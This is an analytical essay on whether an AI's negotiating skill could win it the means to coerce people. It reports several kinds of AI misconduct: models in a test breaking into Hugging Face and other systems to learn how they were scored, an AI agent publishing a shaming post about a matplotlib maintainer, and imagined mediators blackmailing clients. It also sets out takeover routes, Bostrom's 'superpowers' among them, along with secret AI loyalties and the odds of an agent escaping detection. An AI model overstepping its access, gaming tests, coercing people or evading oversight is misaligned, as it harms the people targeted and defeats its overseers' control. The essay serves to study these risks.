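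Models are not always willing to coerce when told to. Across all of Smith's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in only 17 of the 2,221 runs in which it was told to coerce, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four of 2,240. In the tests where one agent reviewed another's requests, coercion had a smaller and less consistent effect than persuasion or deception, partly because some models refused to attempt it.

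Refusals make average success rates hard to interpret. Suppose one model makes threats in 10% of runs and succeeds in half of those, while another makes threats in every run and succeeds in 5%. Both succeed through threats in 5% of all runs, even though the first is much better at coercion and much less willing to attempt it. Someone choosing a model to deploy would want to know the overall rate, but someone worried about what a criminal could do with a model whose refusals had been removed would want to know how often its threats work when it makes them.

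Smith and her co-authors therefore report the effect of the instruction separately from the effect in runs where the agent attempted coercion. A model may make threats mainly when they look likely to succeed, so the figure for actual attempts could overstate what coercion can achieve. They found signs that it did.

Willingness can also change faster than ability. Payne's simulation suggests that adding a deadline may be enough to change willingness, so he argues that safety tests should vary how much time a model thinks it has. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it was the most peaceful of the three models.

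## Whether skill can obtain the means

In the experiments and simulations described so far, the researchers decided who would have a gate, a nuclear arsenal or tools for causing trouble. Outside these studies, people can acquire leverage themselves. The gifted negotiator might save up and buy a well, or persuade the owner's partners to side with her, and in ten years have the means to coerce the council.

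People who trace coercion to skill can make a strong case in reply that a skilled negotiator without the means of coercion just hasn't acquired them yet. Owners sell these means, lend them, guard them badly and entrust them to people they like. Someone who reads others well and makes believable promises has an advantage in most of these situations. She needs only one success to start, because each gain makes the next one easier. With money, for example, she can hire helpers, who can get her into places she couldn't enter alone.

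### Bostrom's superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known argument of this kind about AI in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world:

| Superpower | What it could obtain |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | More intelligence, and through it other skills |
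| Strategising | Distant goals, in spite of opposition |
| Social manipulation | Supporters, and escape from human control |
| Hacking | Stolen hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Money |

Only social manipulation is close to negotiating skill, but a system that had it might be able to get the rest. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that such a system could get human researchers to improve it. The reader also thought that a system with plenty of money, which it could get through business or hacking, might manage this with only ordinary social skills.

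Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world. A system that far ahead would presumably soon obtain the means it lacked. But GPT-5 is nowhere near that standard as a negotiator, and we can infer little from the argument about a system that is merely better than most people. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI hides its plans while it prepares, which makes sense only if people could still stop it at that stage.

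The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals, but Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not control them, and Davis asks whether a supercomputer might likewise be far more intelligent than us without controlling us.

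The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a modest advantage in persuasion could be enough for the leading AI companies, whose systems talk to almost a billion people and write code that runs nearly everywhere. A modest advantage is easier to believe in than superiority over the whole world. But it matters so much only because these companies already have the users and the code. A newcomer with the same talent and no users would be in the same position as the gifted negotiator.

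### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo looks for precedents in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec empire with a few hundred Spaniards, and Francisco Pizarro did much the same to the Incas. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo thinks they needed their better technology but that it was far from overwhelming. Their guns took two minutes to reload, and many of the Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. He describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process in which the conqueror defeats one rival at a time, persuades people that he is the one to obey, and takes his new allies into the next battle.

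According to one estimate from the discussion after the talk, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. If that is right, 500 Spaniards would have been part of an army of 25,000. If each victory doubles an invader's force, six victories are enough to make it more than fifty times as large. An invader with an 80% chance of winning each battle has a 26% chance of winning all six, while one with a 90% chance has a 53% chance. A small advantage in each battle can therefore make a large difference over a campaign, which is the most persuasive part of Kokotajlo's case.

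By the same arithmetic, a few invaders of modest ability will win six times in a row by luck, which is a reason to be careful with famous conquerors. Kokotajlo mentions perhaps six to twelve other expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and died, and says that Cortés and Pizarro nearly died too. Most of these expeditions never found an empire to conquer, so they don't show how often the strategy fails. In Kokotajlo's favour, he knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be others like them, and found Afonso after a 20-minute search.

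Historians object, more basically, that the Spaniards did not conquer Mexico by themselves. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo argues that they could not have done it without allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs contributed tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, food, local knowledge and a safe place to retreat to, and they could claim to have recruited Cortés as much as he recruited them. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, reports that native people saw the conquest as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards were important but secondary.

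Tlaxcala joined Cortés only after fighting him in two battles in September 1519, so its leaders had already seen what horses and steel could do. They also had an enemy they wanted to defeat. A Spaniard with Cortés's gift for diplomacy but no soldiers would have had much less to offer them.

The allies got less than they expected. According to Carballo, a victorious state in central Mexico usually took tribute and left the losers to run their own affairs, whereas Spain was starting to rule its conquests directly. Tlaxcala did keep some autonomy for the rest of the century. Cortés may have outwitted its leaders, or the two sides may have meant different things by an alliance.

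ICT, a Native American news outlet, summarises Restall's explanation of the Aztec defeat as contagious disease, local political rivalries and Spanish steel. Disease can't explain Afonso's success, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same infections as the Portuguese, but he did arrive with warships. All three men could use force before they had any local allies. Their careers are good evidence that a small force can grow quickly through alliances, and so that a party's initial means are a poor guide to what it may control later, but they are weak evidence about someone who starts with no force at all.

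### Buying the means

Trade is the route that best suits a negotiator. Suppose the water owner would sell his wells and pumping station for £3 million, their value as a business. They are worth more to a buyer who can also use them to coerce the council. In the earlier example, the negotiator could make the council expect £1.1 million of harm from wells whose owner had threatened it in vain, so she can afford to pay more than they are worth to him. The means of coercion tend to be worth most to the people who would use them most skilfully, so those people will tend to acquire them in a free market.

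She first has to find the money. If her savings grow by 20% a year, she will need just over 25 years starting from £30,000, or half that starting from £300,000. At 20% a month, she could do it from £30,000 in about two years, but hardly anyone can sustain that return for long. She could also borrow against the income from the wells, as people who buy businesses often do, if a lender trusted her.

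Everyone she deals with has to agree, but the owner agrees only to a sale and the bank only to a loan. Neither has to approve of what she does with the wells afterwards, so the need for consent protects the town only if somebody works out her purpose in time. The council would then have good reason to outbid her, since her threat could cost it up to £1.1 million. It could also forbid anyone to cut off customers who have paid.

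Readers of *Superintelligence 8* argued about a similar case on a much larger scale. One feared that an AI system could gain a large part of the world's wealth just by trading shares very well. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets rather than allow this, and that anyone who wanted to buy shares would have to turn up in person and sign for them. Wealth consists largely of claims that other people agree to honour, and they can stop honouring them. A well is safer because its owner can close the valve even if others stop respecting his title to it.

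### Breaking in

An agent that can break into computer systems doesn't need anyone's consent. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that during an internal test its models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later reported that the models had compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, and had gained access to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they got into other companies' systems.

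OpenAI's summary of the models' misconduct lists unauthorised communication and break-ins, but no threat or demand. According to Fortune (2026), the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass a test. METR, a research organisation that examined the incident, later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. On either account, a threat would have been of little use because the models could simply take the information, which in Schelling's terms is closer to brute force than to coercion.

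This kind of access could still have given them leverage. An intruder might find a damaging secret, like the one planted in the simulated blackmail study, or lock files that the victim couldn't restore. It would then face the same problems as a ransomware gang.

Breaking into computers takes technical skill, not skill at reading people, so the incident doesn't show that a good negotiator can acquire the means to coerce. Few human mediators could have done it. But a general-purpose AI model may have both kinds of skill. OpenAI's GPT-5 bargained well against business students, and less than a year after its release, its successors were breaking into other companies' systems. Someone who judged an AI mediator only by how it negotiated might overlook its technical skill, the ability most likely to give it something to threaten with.

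The models also started from a good position, because OpenAI was running them on its own computers, with reduced safeguards, to test their ability to attack systems. An agent that began with less access might have failed. Most of what the public knows about this comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

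### Means that come with the mediator's role

People may also hand the means of coercion to a mediator because she is good at her job. Designers have proposed AI mediators that interview each side in private and AI arbitrators that hold the parties' money until a dispute is over. Others want AI auditors to read a company's confidential records and check that it is keeping an agreement. They hope people will reveal more to a secure machine than to each other, which would make more deals possible. They also warn that such confidential systems could help price-fixers, criminals and people planning a coup.

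Suppose Aruna is selling a house to Mohan, and each tells a mediator their limit. They would otherwise settle near £60,000, but if Mohan learned Aruna's limit and she didn't learn his, he might hold the price down to £53,000. The mediator could threaten to tell him, and Aruna would lose up to £7,000 if it did. To make this threat, the mediator needs only the information Aruna gave it so that it could mediate.

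A human mediator who did this would soon have no clients. But a system that mediates many disputes at once could collect many secrets before it used any of them. The fear of losing its reputation restrains a mediator only if it values the future enough. Suppose a mediation company has 1,000 open cases, each with £7,000 at stake, and earns £500,000 a year in fees. By blackmailing everyone at once, it could take at most £7 million, and it would lose its future business. At an interest rate of 5%, that business is worth £10 million, so the company does better to stay honest. At 10%, it is worth only £5 million, so a purely self-interested company would be tempted.

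The power to enforce an agreement creates similar problems. An arbitrator that can release Mohan's money can also withhold it, which could put pressure on Aruna if she has to pay for another house by Friday. If many mediation services used the same AI model, a fault in it could affect all their customers at once.

Mediation depends more directly on negotiating skill than any other way of obtaining means, because people choose mediators for their judgement and tact. It is also fairly easy to restrict without making the mediator less skilful. The parties can have one system hear their confidences and another hold their money. They can insist that the first system delete what they told it when the case ends, and keep a right of appeal to a human being. Aruna can also refuse to reveal her limit, at the risk of missing a deal that would have suited both parties.

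### Lending skill to people who have means

An AI system can contribute to coercion without acquiring the means itself, because someone who already has them can use its skill. In the earlier illustration of A and B, an armed A with a bargaining weight of 0.1 does best to leave its weapon unused and keep its 30. If A hired an agent that raised its weight to 0.9, it would get 56, but the agent would be worth nothing to A without the weapon.

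B can hire an agent too. If both use the same model and bargain equally well, A gets 40, which is less than 56 but 10 more than A could get when it bargained badly without help. The shared gains in skill cancel only in part here, whereas Dafoe and his co-authors expect such gains to cancel. Cheap negotiating agents would make threats profitable for people who have always had the power to hurt others but bargained too badly to use it.

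A ransomware gang could use such an agent to read stolen files, estimate what the victim can afford and write the gang's messages. The gang would still be the coercer, but it could negotiate competently even if none of its members were good at it.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers what the same partnership could do for people who control governments, armies or AI companies. The research organisation starts from the fact that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey. This is close to Patel's view that power comes from authority and trust. Forethought fears that AI could remove this dependence in three ways:

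- leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them;
- whoever builds AI systems could give them secret loyalties, which would be hard to detect;
- a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, persuade the public, design weapons or attack computers.

Negotiating skill matters only to the last of these, where it is one of several useful abilities. The first two make the human leader's skill matter less, since a ruler with an army of obedient machines no longer has to win over his generals. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A ruler who controlled an equivalent force of military robots might not need to be persuasive at all.

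Forethought says these forecasts depend on AI much more advanced than what existed in April 2025. Many of its recommendations concern means, such as buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure that no one person can command enough of it to stage a coup. But it also wants developers to share their most capable systems with several independent groups so that no faction has better strategic advice than everyone else, which would be unnecessary if only means mattered.

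### Publishing an attack on someone

Almost anyone can publish an accusation. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name crabby-rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a free program that many scientists use to draw charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteer maintainers, rejected the change because the project accepts contributions only from people. The agent then wrote a blog post accusing him of prejudice and replied with a link to it (Willison, 2026).

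Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the post as a 1,100-word attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and he published a detailed reply the same day. Shambaugh told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that the attack hadn't bothered him personally and that he was keener on volunteering than before. He didn't think the post was libellous.

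It isn't certain that the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh found that its account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the post appeared eight hours in. A reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) wrote that nobody could know without seeing the agent's instructions. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and claimed to have left it alone. Shambaugh finds this claim plausible, but the operator had an obvious reason to make it.

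The agent needed only a free account and a website, which is about as close as anyone can come to having means without owning anything. The case also shows how little such means may achieve. The agent had already done the harm, so Shambaugh could not avoid it by giving in. It could have offered to take the post down, but Shambaugh's colleagues could read his reply and make up their own minds. A better negotiator might have picked a different target, since Shambaugh understood AI agents, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet and had several hours free to answer.

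Someone with none of these advantages might have given in. The law against libel and extortion can deal with an offender who has a handful of victims, but Shambaugh worries most that one person may soon be able to direct many agents at thousands of people. But accusations do less harm as they become more common, because readers stop believing them. True and damaging information would give an agent much stronger leverage, but the agent would have to find it first.

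### Getting caught on the way

An agent needs time to acquire means, and other people may notice. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody discovers what the agent is doing and stops it. The agent has a 28% chance of finishing if it needs 25 months, and an 86% chance if it needs only three. But moving faster usually attracts more attention, so speed helps most when nobody is watching closely. If the monthly chance of discovery rises to 30%, the agent that needs three months has only a 34% chance of finishing, slightly better than the slower agent's 28%.

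The Hugging Face incident suggests that the people monitoring AI agents may not be very good at it. Axios reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs, or failed to act on them, in the weeks before the breach, even though it was running the test itself. A company that can't tell what its agents are doing inside its own network would probably find it even harder to notice one that was discreetly building relationships or accumulating money.

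Once someone notices, an AI agent is easier to stop than Cortés was. It runs on computers whose owner can switch them off, as the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh eventually did. Stopping it is harder if it has copied itself elsewhere or its owner wants it to continue. Cleverness also can't replace some kinds of physical work. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production, and much of that time went on building and testing.

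Targets can protect themselves without knowing who plans to threaten them. A council that digs its own well reduces the leverage of the water supply's current owner and of anyone who might buy him out. But a well costs money, and a town will seldom spend it on a danger it can't see. A skilled negotiator therefore has the best chance against targets that depend on a single supplier and have never had a reason to worry about it.
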